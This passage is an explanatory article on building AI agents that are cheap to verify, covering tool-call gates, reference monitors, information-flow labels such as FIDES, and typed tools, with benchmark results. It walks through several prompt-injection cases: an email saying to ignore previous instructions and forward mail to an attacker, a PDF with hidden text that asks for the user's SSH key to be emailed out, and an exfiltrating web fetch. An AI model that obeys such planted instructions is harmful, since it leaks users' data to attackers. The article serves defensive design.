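# Building AI agents that are cheap to verify instead of auditing them afterward

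## What makes an agent cheap or expensive to verify

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes the task. Most of its actions are tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, usually a function name and its arguments, that the model writes as text and ordinary software carries out, for instance by sending an email, reading a file or running a command. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application around the model decides whether to execute a request, so a check can run before execution.

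Verifying an agent means establishing that its behavior stays within a specification, an exact statement of what the agent must or must not do. Developers can prepare for this when they build the agent by limiting it to actions that are easy to check. They can also build a general agent with wide freedom and audit it afterward, judging it from its logs, outputs and behavior in tests. The effort either approach takes depends heavily on what the agent can do.

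### One task, two agents

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker has also sent an email to the mailbox, telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. This is prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because the loop appends every tool result to the conversation that holds the user's request, and the model receives the whole conversation as one string of text. Training and filters make the model less likely to follow these instructions, but they don't guarantee that it won't. If it does, it takes a consequential action, which is a tool call that changes something outside the agent or sends data out.

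If the agent has a shell (a command line on the user's computer) and open network access, anyone who wants to be sure that the attacker receives nothing must account for every way data can leave the machine. The agent could send a stolen email through the mail program, or put its text in the address of a web request or in a domain name lookup. It could also copy the email into a folder that syncs with a cloud service, or schedule a job to send it next week. Some of the commands it runs will be programs that it wrote a minute earlier and that no human has read.

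Now suppose that trusted software collects the Project X emails and puts them into the prompt, and that the agent's only tool is send(recipients, text). Whatever the model writes, the agent can only send text to some addresses. One line of code can compare the recipients with the manager's address. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it produces a call with the wrong address, and the software blocks that call.

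| What a checker must establish | Shell and open network | Only send(recipients, text) |
|---|---|---|
| Where data can go | No command, and no program that a command starts, has a route out other than the permitted email | The recipients field holds the manager's address and nothing else |
| What data leaves | The content of all outgoing traffic, including encoded or encrypted data | The text field of one message |
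| What else changes | The agent deletes no files, alters no settings, installs no software and schedules no jobs | Nothing to check, since no other tool exists |
| Whether the summary is accurate | Comparison with the emails | Comparison with the emails |

The last row is the same for both agents. An attacker who cannot redirect the message can still write that the project is two weeks ahead of schedule, and the false claim will reach the manager through a permitted call. The address check can also fail if the source of the manager's address is wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing rules on tool calls, gives the case of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. The narrow tool still reduces an open-ended search for routes out of the machine to two definite questions, whether the address is correct and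 whether the message is true.

### Before, during and after the action

A checker can act at three moments, with different information at each. Before the run, it has the user's request, the list of tools and perhaps a complete plan or program. It does not yet have the emails, so it can't check the attacker's text or the model's response to it. Refusing at this point is the least disruptive option because the agent has done nothing that would need to be undone.

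During the run, just before a tool call executes, the checker has the exact arguments and the history so far, so it can now detect an outside address in the recipients field. The agent's later actions are still unknown, so copying a file into a shared folder could be harmless or the first step of a leak. After the run, the whole record is available, including the consequences. This is the best time to work out what went wrong, but it is too late to stop an email from reaching an attacker.

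*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checking ordinary software before it runs with checking it during the run. A check before the run does not slow the program down, while a check during the run usually does. A check during the run may also detect a violation so late that the system has to roll back a half-finished computation. Rollback works for files and databases but not for email. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the outside world, therefore puts changes to stored data in a staging area, where they take effect only if they pass the check. It holds messages to outside parties before sending them, because their effects are irreversible once sent. Where violations are rare, checking actions just before they take effect also adds less overhead than blocking each one when the agent proposes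 it.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a general argument that checks at these moments are not interchangeable. A checker can tell whether a plan fits the user's intent and the applicable policy before the agent observes anything. Whether the current state of the world permits the plan can be checked only after observation, and whether the execution is safe only while it is under way. They conclude that no single safeguard can certify all three. Their main example is a care robot, and their third layer concerns physical motion, so the case for exactly three layers is weak for an agent that handles email. The point about information still applies, because no check made before the agent opens the mailbox can take account of what the attacker wrote in it.

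Research has so far favored checking before execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, of which 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterward. Most of the 15 need a workflow that someone has laid out in advance, but an agent with a shell decides its steps as it goes.

### What a checker can decide and what a monitor can stop

Checking before the run is not sufficient in general, because no tool can determine for every program whether it will ever do a forbidden thing. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide from a program whether what it computes has a given property, for any property that some programs have and others lack.

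The same reasoning applies to forbidden actions, such as emailing the attacker. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a given program will ever email the attacker. Take any program A and build a program T that runs A, discarding everything A tries to output, and then emails the attacker. T emails the attacker if and only if A eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Hamlen and colleagues state the general result that guaranteeing a program will never produce some prohibited event is as hard as the halting problem.

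Rice's theorem excludes only a method that works on all programs and never errs, and Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions. A checker can also choose to err in one direction, rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. Limiting the program helps too. No checker can decide for every program whether it ever stops, but a checker can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps by simulating those steps on every input the program could read in that time. The theorem applies to the email agent with a shell, because a shell lets the agent write and run arbitrary programs. The agent with only a send function runs no programs of its own, and each of its possible actions is a list of addresses paired with a text.

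A monitor that watches the execution gets around the halting problem by waiting. It does not have to predict whether a program will ever email the attacker, because it can stop the email when the program is about to send it. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. Three conditions are necessary:

- The policy must be a test that each execution passes or fails on its own, without reference to other executions.
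- Once a partial execution has failed the test, no continuation can repair the failure.
- Every execution that fails must already have failed after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens, such as the agent emailing anyone except the manager. "The agent eventually sends the summary" is not a safety property, because the agent might still send it later, so a monitor can never declare failure while the agent is still running. Strict secrecy isn't a safety property either, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run. No monitor can enforce some safety properties, which is why Hamlen and colleagues treat Schneider's class as an upper bound.

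Monitors meant to protect secrets therefore enforce rules stricter than secrecy requires. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending any message after reading a file. A two-state machine can enforce this rule. The machine starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on permits every step except a send.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, applies the same device to agents. In one example, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. The monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, so the injected call fails. The user still gets the summary because the task doesn't need that tool. Dongol proves that this protection holds for every fixed plan when each injection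 is a single call, provided that the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them.

The same rule would be useless for the Project X task, because the agent has to send a message after reading the emails. A rule about recipients still works, because it lets the agent send the message but restricts where it may go. Both rules depend on a complete definition of sending. Schneider warned that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. That could take extensive research if the agent has a shell and an open network, but no search is needed if the agent can send only through a single function.

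### The reference monitor and least privilege

Security engineers were designing systems to be easy to check long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the Air Force, recommended building on a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to data, programs or devices against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

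The third requirement concerns how much work verification takes. Anderson's panel considered a commercial operating system of the time and found it too large to qualify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. The panel also had little faith in the alternative of hiring "tiger teams" to break into a system and then repairing the flaws they found. If a team failed to break in, the only warranted conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown, and the panel knew of no team that had failed.

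*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three requirements to agents. Its monitor is a proxy, a program that sits between the model and the server that runs the tools. Every tool call passes through the proxy, which runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify. The proxy applies its rules in a fixed order, so engineers can test each layer of rules separately. This design works only if the agent has no other path to the outside. An agent with a shell and an open network can bypass the proxy by contacting a server directly.

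Least privilege closes such paths. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle in a 1975 paper that Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces for a university course. Under it, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The principle is best known for limiting the damage from an accident or attack. It also helps with verification. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, fewer programs could have misused it, so fewer need an audit.

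They also advised basing access on permission instead of exclusion. An faulty list of permitted recipients will eventually block a legitimate email and somebody will complain, whereas nobody notices in normal use if a list of forbidden recipients is faulty and lets the attacker's address through.

### The cost of verification and the capability tax

Verification imposes three burdens, measured in different units. One is computation per action. Schneider observed that the amount depends on how often the monitor has to step in. It can be very large if the monitor checks after every machine instruction, but it is small if the monitor checks at points where the system pauses anyway. A tool call is such a pause, and comparing two addresses takes negligible time next to the model's work in producing the call. Having a second language model read every call takes far more computation.

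Verification also takes people's time, which they spend writing rules, approving actions and reading logs. A single approval seems to take little time, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people review each request less carefully and their approval becomes less useful.

The remaining burden is the amount of software that people must trust, meaning all the code whose failure could let a forbidden action through. It rarely falls to zero. The core of *Agenra* has machine-checked proofs, but its guarantees still depend on the compiler, the scanners that classify data and the protection of the path between the monitor and the tools. They also depend on a complete policy, because the monitor can't enforce missing rules. Developers can often reduce one burden by increasing another. Using a second model to review actions saves people time, but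 it takes more computation and adds a component to the trusted software that is far too large for the complete analysis Anderson asked for.

Restricting an agent can make it easier to verify, but it also imposes a capability tax, meaning that the agent completes fewer tasks, or works more slowly or at greater expense, than an unrestricted one. The send-only agent cannot open a spreadsheet to check a figure in one of the emails, or find out that the manager is on leave and write to the deputy instead. Some of the tax follows from the theory above. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe will reject some safe programs, and a monitor that protects secrets by forbidding messages will block some harmless ones.

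Security results alone don't measure how much a verifiable design reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by the paper's criterion, so developers have to measure task completion separately. Costa and colleagues did so for FIDES, an agent design that tracks where data came from, and found that its extra machinery lowered utility on a benchmark by 6.3 percent even with the policy checks switched off.

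Six approaches divide the work of verification differently. Fixed rules use ordinary software between the model and its tools to compare each call with a written policy. Typed tools and restricted programming languages limit what the agent can express, so a checker can reject many bad actions before anything runs. Sandboxes let the agent act freely inside an isolated environment and concentrate the checking at the boundary. Readable reasoning lets a monitor read what the model writes before it acts, which may reveal a bad intention. Small steps divide a large problem into pieces that people or other models can check separately. Advocates of auditing afterward would leave the general agent its freedom and build better tools for judging what it has done.

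## Checking every action against fixed rules

The most direct way to apply Anderson's reference monitor to an AI agent is to have a policy check, a fixed rule outside the language model, allow or block each tool call the model proposes. Even an attacker who can make the model propose any call still has to get past the check, which doesn't follow instructions in emails.

### A finite list of actions behind a gate

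Bhattarai and Vu (2026), two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe such a gate in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The developer writes a finite list of action types, specifies the kind of value each parameter takes, and sets rules for when each action may run. To propose an action, the model chooses from the list and fills in the parameters. The gate checks every proposal with a function σ(action, parameters, context) that returns allow or deny. The context includes the user's identity, the session and the origin of the data. No language model takes part in the decision. If the action is allowed, a small trusted program executes it by translating it into a real tool call.

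The paper's example is a research assistant with six actions: searching for documents, reading them, summarizing them, writing to its memory, sending email and declassifying data, which means releasing confidential data for wider use. A PDF contains hidden text instructing the agent to email out the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The model may follow this instruction and propose the email, but the gate blocks it because the key came from a confidential source and no declassification came before the email. The rule for declassification must also be strict, because injected text could instruct the agent to declassify the key before emailing it.

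Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about this gate states that if σ is deterministic and correct, involves no language model, and applies to every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or for which σ returns deny. The theorem follows almost immediately from its premises, so the difficulty is in making them true. The theorem no longer applies if the translating program has a bug or the agent can reach the mail server by a second route.

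Even when the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the agent's actions are authorized, not that they are good. A user who is allowed to send email can send harmful email through the agent, and the gate will let it pass. In the Project X task from the previous section, the gate will also pass a false summary addressed to the right manager.

A rule's effect also depends on exactly what it refers to. In one of Dongol's examples, the user must approve outgoing messages, but each approval covers the send tool and not a particular message. The user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a different message containing private data. The monitor allows that message, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, the monitor blocks the injected message instead.

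### Why training the model is not enough

Bhattarai and Vu explain why training a model to ignore injected instructions can't guarantee that it will. The model processes the user's request and an attacker's email with the same computation, and the markers that separate them are text that the attacker can imitate. Whether the agent is allowed to send a file to some address also depends on who owns the file and what the user has permitted, and the model can't determine this from the text it receives. Even a model trained to be helpful may therefore follow a helpful-sounding instruction from the wrong person.

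They state part of this as a theorem, that an attacker can forge any boundary a model learns from text alone, but their proof is a sketch that comes close to assuming its conclusion. Dongol cites more persuasive experimental evidence from Milad Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defenses by adapting their attacks to those defenses.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Filters for suspicious text reduced the number of successful attacks, but sending commands and user data through separate channels created a real boundary, because the database no longer ran user data as commands. A gate does something comparable for an agent, because its decision depends on the structured call and where the data came from.

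Even checks more complex than comparing two addresses can be fast. Bhattarai and Vu set a target of under 50 milliseconds per decision but did not measure whether they met it. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a gate that turns each proposed action into a logical formula and uses a solver to check it against safety rules. In a test with bank transfers, the core computation averaged 0.44 milliseconds, while a language model's response often takes seconds. They too assume that the agent can reach the outside world only through the gate.

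One objection is that a finite list is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a developer can extend the list to cover any legitimate use, as long as it never includes unbounded, free-form execution. That is a reasonable answer for an assistant that handles email and calendars, but a poor one for a coding agent, whose main tool is a shell. The developer could add "run this command" to the list, but the gate would then have to judge what an arbitrary program will do, which is impossible in general by Rice's theorem.

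### Labels that follow the data

A gate that checks only the tool's name and the recipient can't determine whether a message contains a secret. Information-flow control provides that information through labels on the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article for developers, describes the method in three steps: labeling all data that enters the agent, passing the labels on to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checking the labels before each tool call.

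In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, a label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent mixes data, the result takes the stricter value of each part. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read the result. In symbols, combining data with labels (t₁, R₁) and (t₂, R₂) gives

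(the less trusted of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document, and Bob, Cem and Dora may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text that draws on both. *APPA* (2026), a later design that also treats the model as untrusted, uses the same rule.

In Microsoft's example, this rule prevents a leak even though there is no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes is labeled with only the people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The software therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, the intersection would include Marco and the reply could go out.

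The software applies the rule to everything in the model's context, because it can't reliably determine which parts influenced a given output. The labels are in fields outside the text, where an injected instruction can't alter them. They must also stay attached to data that the agent stores. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that serves a research group and saves one user's preferred crystallography methods in a shared memory. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may reveal unpublished work unless the memory entry still carries the first user's label.

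Someone has to supply the first labels, and the later checks are unreliable if those labels are wrong. For email, Costa and colleagues take the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files and issues from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In that release, if a developer forgets to label a tool, its data counts as trusted and public.

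### Two policies and one email

Each tool has a policy that sets a ceiling for the labels on a call. Write x ⊑ y if label y is at least as restrictive as label x. A call f(a₁, …, aₙ) has a label ℓ on the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ on each argument. The policy consists of ceilings π_f and π₁, …, πₙ, and the software allows the call only if ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft team that includes several designers of FIDES, name two basic policies in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*:

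- **Trusted action.** The decision to make the call came from a context that holds only trusted data, and so did every argument that needs to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who will receive the data may read it.

They require a trusted action for consequential calls in general. For calls that send data out, they accept either policy.

In the Project X task, suppose the user and the manager both received the genuine emails, and the attacker wrote only to the user. After the agent reads all of the emails, its context is untrusted and the user is the only permitted reader. If the model then follows the injected instruction and tries to send the top email to the attacker's address, the call fails both policies.

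The legitimate call fails too. The same untrusted context rules out a trusted action, and the manager is no longer a permitted reader because they never received the attacker's email. The attacker gets no data but stops the user's task with one email.

The policies also leave some leaks open. Permitted flow does not prevent injection, so an attacker could still make the agent send the manager something embarrassing that the manager is entitled to read. Neither policy covers what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books a lawyer whenever a confidential email mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the booking can infer the lawsuit. Costa and colleagues prove that their checks prevent direct flows of secret data, a property called explicit secrecy, but they accept the remaining leaks. Preventing those would essentially require forbidding every outwardly visible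 call after the agent has read anything secret.

### A second model to read untrusted text

FIDES avoids blocking the legitimate email by keeping the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, from reading untrusted text. It adapts a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. If someone has to read the contents, the planner sends the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The Project X task then takes three calls:

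1. read_emails(topic = "Project X"), which puts the emails in variable #1
2. query_llm("Summarize the progress", #1), which puts the summary in variable #2
3. send_message(to = manager, message = #2)

The planner has read only the user's request, so its decision to send the message is a trusted action. The recipient also comes from trusted data. The policy allows the message to be untrusted.

The attacker's text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools but can still return a bad answer. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes it produce an empty summary. Dongol's analysis of the pattern raises a worse possibility, that a corrupted answer may depend on everything in the query, including secrets, so an injected email could put a confidential line from another email into the summary for the manager. The developer could prevent this by requiring a permitted flow as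 well as a trusted action, but then the attacker could again stop the task with one email.

The pattern works here because the agent can plan the whole task before it reads any email. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response solve it whatever the data contain. For these tasks, protection can reduce performance very little. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, on 84 cases from WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injected text diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and on which of four OpenAI models it used. It never diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent in every configuration because the injected text no longer disrupted its planning.

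A task is data-dependent if the right calls depend on what the agent finds, such as reading the latest three emails and creating a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting. The planner must learn something from untrusted text before it can continue. If it opens the variable and reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later consequential actions. Alternatively, it can ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, while the software forces the answer to be true or false. That single bit is too small to hold an instruction, but it still counts as untrusted, so the developer has to write a looser policy that accepts it. An attacker still controls the bit and can add an unwanted event to the calendar by asking for a meeting.

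This solution fails when the data are themselves instructions. If the user says "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", the next step could be anything, so no short menu of answers covers it. Dongol's proofs leave out agents whose model chooses every call, because these agents have no plan made before the first untrusted read to compare their behavior with. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the pattern by giving the second model tools and restricting them only after it has read untrusted data, which helps with the steps before that point.

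Over long tasks, labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The paper also notes that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside text, such as a software library's documentation, and suggests that a valid signature from a known maintainer could justify a looser label. That would help with documentation but not with ordinary email, where most senders are not known in advance.

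### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They combined each user task with every attacker goal from the same setting, and used an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They treated a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targets it, so all email bodies were untrusted. The models were GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024.

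Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads everything and a strict planner that passes variables around without ever reading untrusted text. The version of FIDES they tested had the quarantined model and could open variables, but lacked the forced true-or-false answers. Without policy checks, and with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped FIDES from opening a variable and doing what the text said. Costa and colleagues write that every planner remains open to attack without policy checks, but in their own results no genuine injection succeeded against the strict planner. With policy checks on, none succeeded against any of the three.

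That zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still registered 20 successes against the basic planner, 14 against the strict one and 3 against FIDES. The researchers examined these cases by hand and excluded them. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked. Others were harmless actions that the policy permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the agent's words, such as by making it recommend a particular destination. FIDES does not try to prevent that kind of attack, although it could badly mislead a user.

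The following table gives the percentage of tasks that each planner completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Planner | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84 | 42 | 84 | 44 |
| Strict variable passing | 47 | 46 | 18 | 20 |
| FIDES | 61 | 50 | 78 | 61 |

Policy checks cut the basic planner's score in half, because the first untrusted item it reads rules out most later actions. FIDES loses fewer points to the checks and gains more from the better model, o1. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have, while o1 handled both better. The extra machinery lowered the score by only 6.3 percentage points with o1, compared with about 24 points with GPT-4o.

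Much of the remaining loss comes from data-dependent tasks, which make up 5 percent of the workspace tasks but more than 40 percent of those in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. One success was accidental. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged by the amounts alone and never opened the untrusted description, so the policy allowed the password change.

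Newer models have improved both sides of this comparison. Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo with models from 2025. With GPT-5, FIDES completed 57 percent of tasks without breaking a policy. Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them, completed 73 percent. An unprotected agent completed 72 percent, so on this benchmark better planning eliminated the loss in task completion.

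AgentDojo's attacks have become too easy to resist. When *Language-Based Agent Control* tested two other protected designs with policy enforcement switched off, every model resisted all 105 attacks. The designs may partly explain this, but the 152 successful injections clearly came from tests of an older generation of models. Better attacks still work. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. Policy checks are therefore justified less by AgentDojo's attack counts than by a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack is used.

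### Actions that are acceptable only one at a time

Each of these checks judges a single agent's calls, but several agents can obey their own rules and together break a shared one. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the accounts. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but if both agents buy at the same time, they spend $105,000, and checking either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

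Sterling's remedy is a single adjudicator that sees the whole state of the system and is the only component that can change it. The agents send it proposals. It checks each one against a list of invariants before accepting it. Invariants are statements that must always be true, such as "total spending is at most $100,000". If the adjudicator has already accepted the $45,000 purchase, it rejects the one for $60,000. Sterling calls the adjudicator a meta-agent, but its check needs no language model. Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, even if the agents make mistakes or follow injected instructions.

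The problem also arises in medical billing. Sterling built the system for billing drug tests under AHCCCS, an Arizona health program. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days, while one who has recently relapsed may have only one every seven days. A patient in the first group has a detailed test on March 23. On March 26, a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent with the old record counts this as the second of three permitted tests. But the screening result moved the patient into the relapse group, so the program won't pay for a second detailed test within seven days. The adjudicator has both the clinical and the billing records, so it can reject the claim.

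The adjudicator also logs each decision with the reason, which makes a later audit easier. But the system needs one trusted component that can read everything, including data that the individual agents cannot see. The proof covers only changes that go through the adjudicator and only the invariants on its list. If someone enters a budget limit of $1,000,000 by mistake, the adjudicator will still enforce it.

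## Typed tools and programs checked before they run

Developers can use types to stop many bad calls before they reach a gate. A type defines which values may appear in a given place and what a program may do with them. If a meeting's length has the type "whole number", software can reject the value "soon" without any information about meetings.

### Four degrees of strictness

Free text is the loosest interface. When an agent writes "send this to my manager", other software has to work out the recipient, and the interface rules nothing out in advance.

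Most agents write their tool calls in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields a call must have and the type of each. Software compares the finished call with the schema, and if it finds an error, such as a missing recipient or a word where a number belongs, the model has to try again.

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in short pieces, choosing each from a probability distribution. Before each choice, the software sets the probability of every piece that would violate the schema to zero and rescales the rest. If p(s) is the model's probability for piece s, and Z is the total probability of all permitted pieces, the new probability is

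p(s) / Z if s is permitted, and 0 otherwise.

As long as it has room to finish, the model can no longer produce a malformed call.

The strictest interface has the agent write a short typed program that combines several calls. A compiler, the software that translates programs into runnable form, checks the whole program before any of it runs. Unlike a schema, which covers one call at a time, a compiler can also check how the calls fit together, for example whether the contents of a confidential file could end up in an outgoing message.

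Even a single call can match its schema and still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four models on 300 restaurant orders from a menu of seven items. With the schema enforced, every order from every model was valid, but the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got only 81 percent exactly right, about the same as without enforcement. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 ordered two with avocado. Another customer mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles, and Gemma-2-2B accepted the order. Qwen3 also accepted pineapple as an addition to a burger, which the menu doesn't offer. A tighter schema could exclude pineapple by listing the permitted additions, but no schema can determine how many bowls should have avocado, because that information is only in the customer's sentence.

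Enforcing a schema may not help models that already write valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were always valid. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), a small pilot study, found that schemas reduced misuse of the interface but did not reduce well-formed calls that did the wrong thing.

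### Whether schemas harm reasoning

Enforcing a schema can also introduce errors. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 requests to schedule meetings. All of the calls were valid both when the prompt merely asked for JSON and when the software enforced the schema, but enforcement lowered the share that were correct from 91.5 percent to 48 percent. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a call to schedule a 180-minute one, which a calendar would accept.

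Ray's explanation is that a small model has little capacity to spare for formatting while it solves a problem. But all 104 failures under the enforced schema included a wrong meeting length, so the cause may be specific to that model and schema. On other tasks, another small model, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement because its JSON was so poor without it.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic questions. Requiring JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered each model's average accuracy. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.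 But when XML was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders instead of calculations.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement itself is harmless. Their proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and assumes that the schema permits the correct answer Y. Enforcement divides the probability of each of Y's T pieces by a Z that is at most 1, so

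P_enforced(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y).

In experiments with open models, enforcing a schema matched or beat free output whenever the prompt and format were the same. The gains were largest, up to 17.4 percent, when the schema also specified something about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters. In these experiments too, models could reason worse inside JSON than in free text.

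This proof is compatible with Ray's result because it concerns one exact string, whereas a tool call usually has several correct forms that differ in field order or spacing. If the schema forbids the form the model would otherwise have produced, enforcement may lead the model to use a form in which it makes more mistakes.

Both sides recommend letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only at the end. When Lee and colleagues had models answer first and then reformat the answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that the same formatting instructions can severely harm weak models' performance without harming that of strong ones. A strong agent that reasons before it writes a call therefore probably loses little accuracy.

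Applying a schema too early can do more damage. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open-weight models stopped calling tools when the software also enforced a schema for the final answer. The schema blocked the text that begins a tool call, so the agents answered in valid JSON without looking anything up. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same failure in an agent that extracts values from technical datasheets. A Qwen model never opened the documents and invented the values and the source text supporting them. Anthropic's models avoided the problem because their interface applies the schema only to the last turn. Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by running the tools first and formatting the answer in a second pass.

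### Access tokens in the type system

A schema can't stop an agent from reading a secret in one valid call and sending it out in the next. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* with TACIT, a system built mainly at EPFL in Lausanne. The agent writes its actions as programs in the programming language Scala, and the compiler accepts or rejects each program before it runs.

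In TACIT, the agent's programs can reach files, the network and other software only through access tokens. An access token is a program value that grants one specific permission, such as using the files in one folder, and that no program can forge. Security papers call it a "capability".

An experimental feature of the Scala compiler records in each value's type which tokens the value may use. A function that turns text into a number has the type `String -> Int` if it uses no tokens. If it also writes to a file through a token f, its type is `String ->{f} Int`. The set in braces must include every token the function uses, and may include others. A function with no tokens is pure, so it can compute a result but cannot write, send or print anything. TACIT forbids language features that would prevent the compiler from tracking a token, such as unchecked type conversions.

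Secret data arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent has no way to take them out. It can only hand a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. This method accepts only pure functions. In the following program, the agent computes the length of a secret key:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
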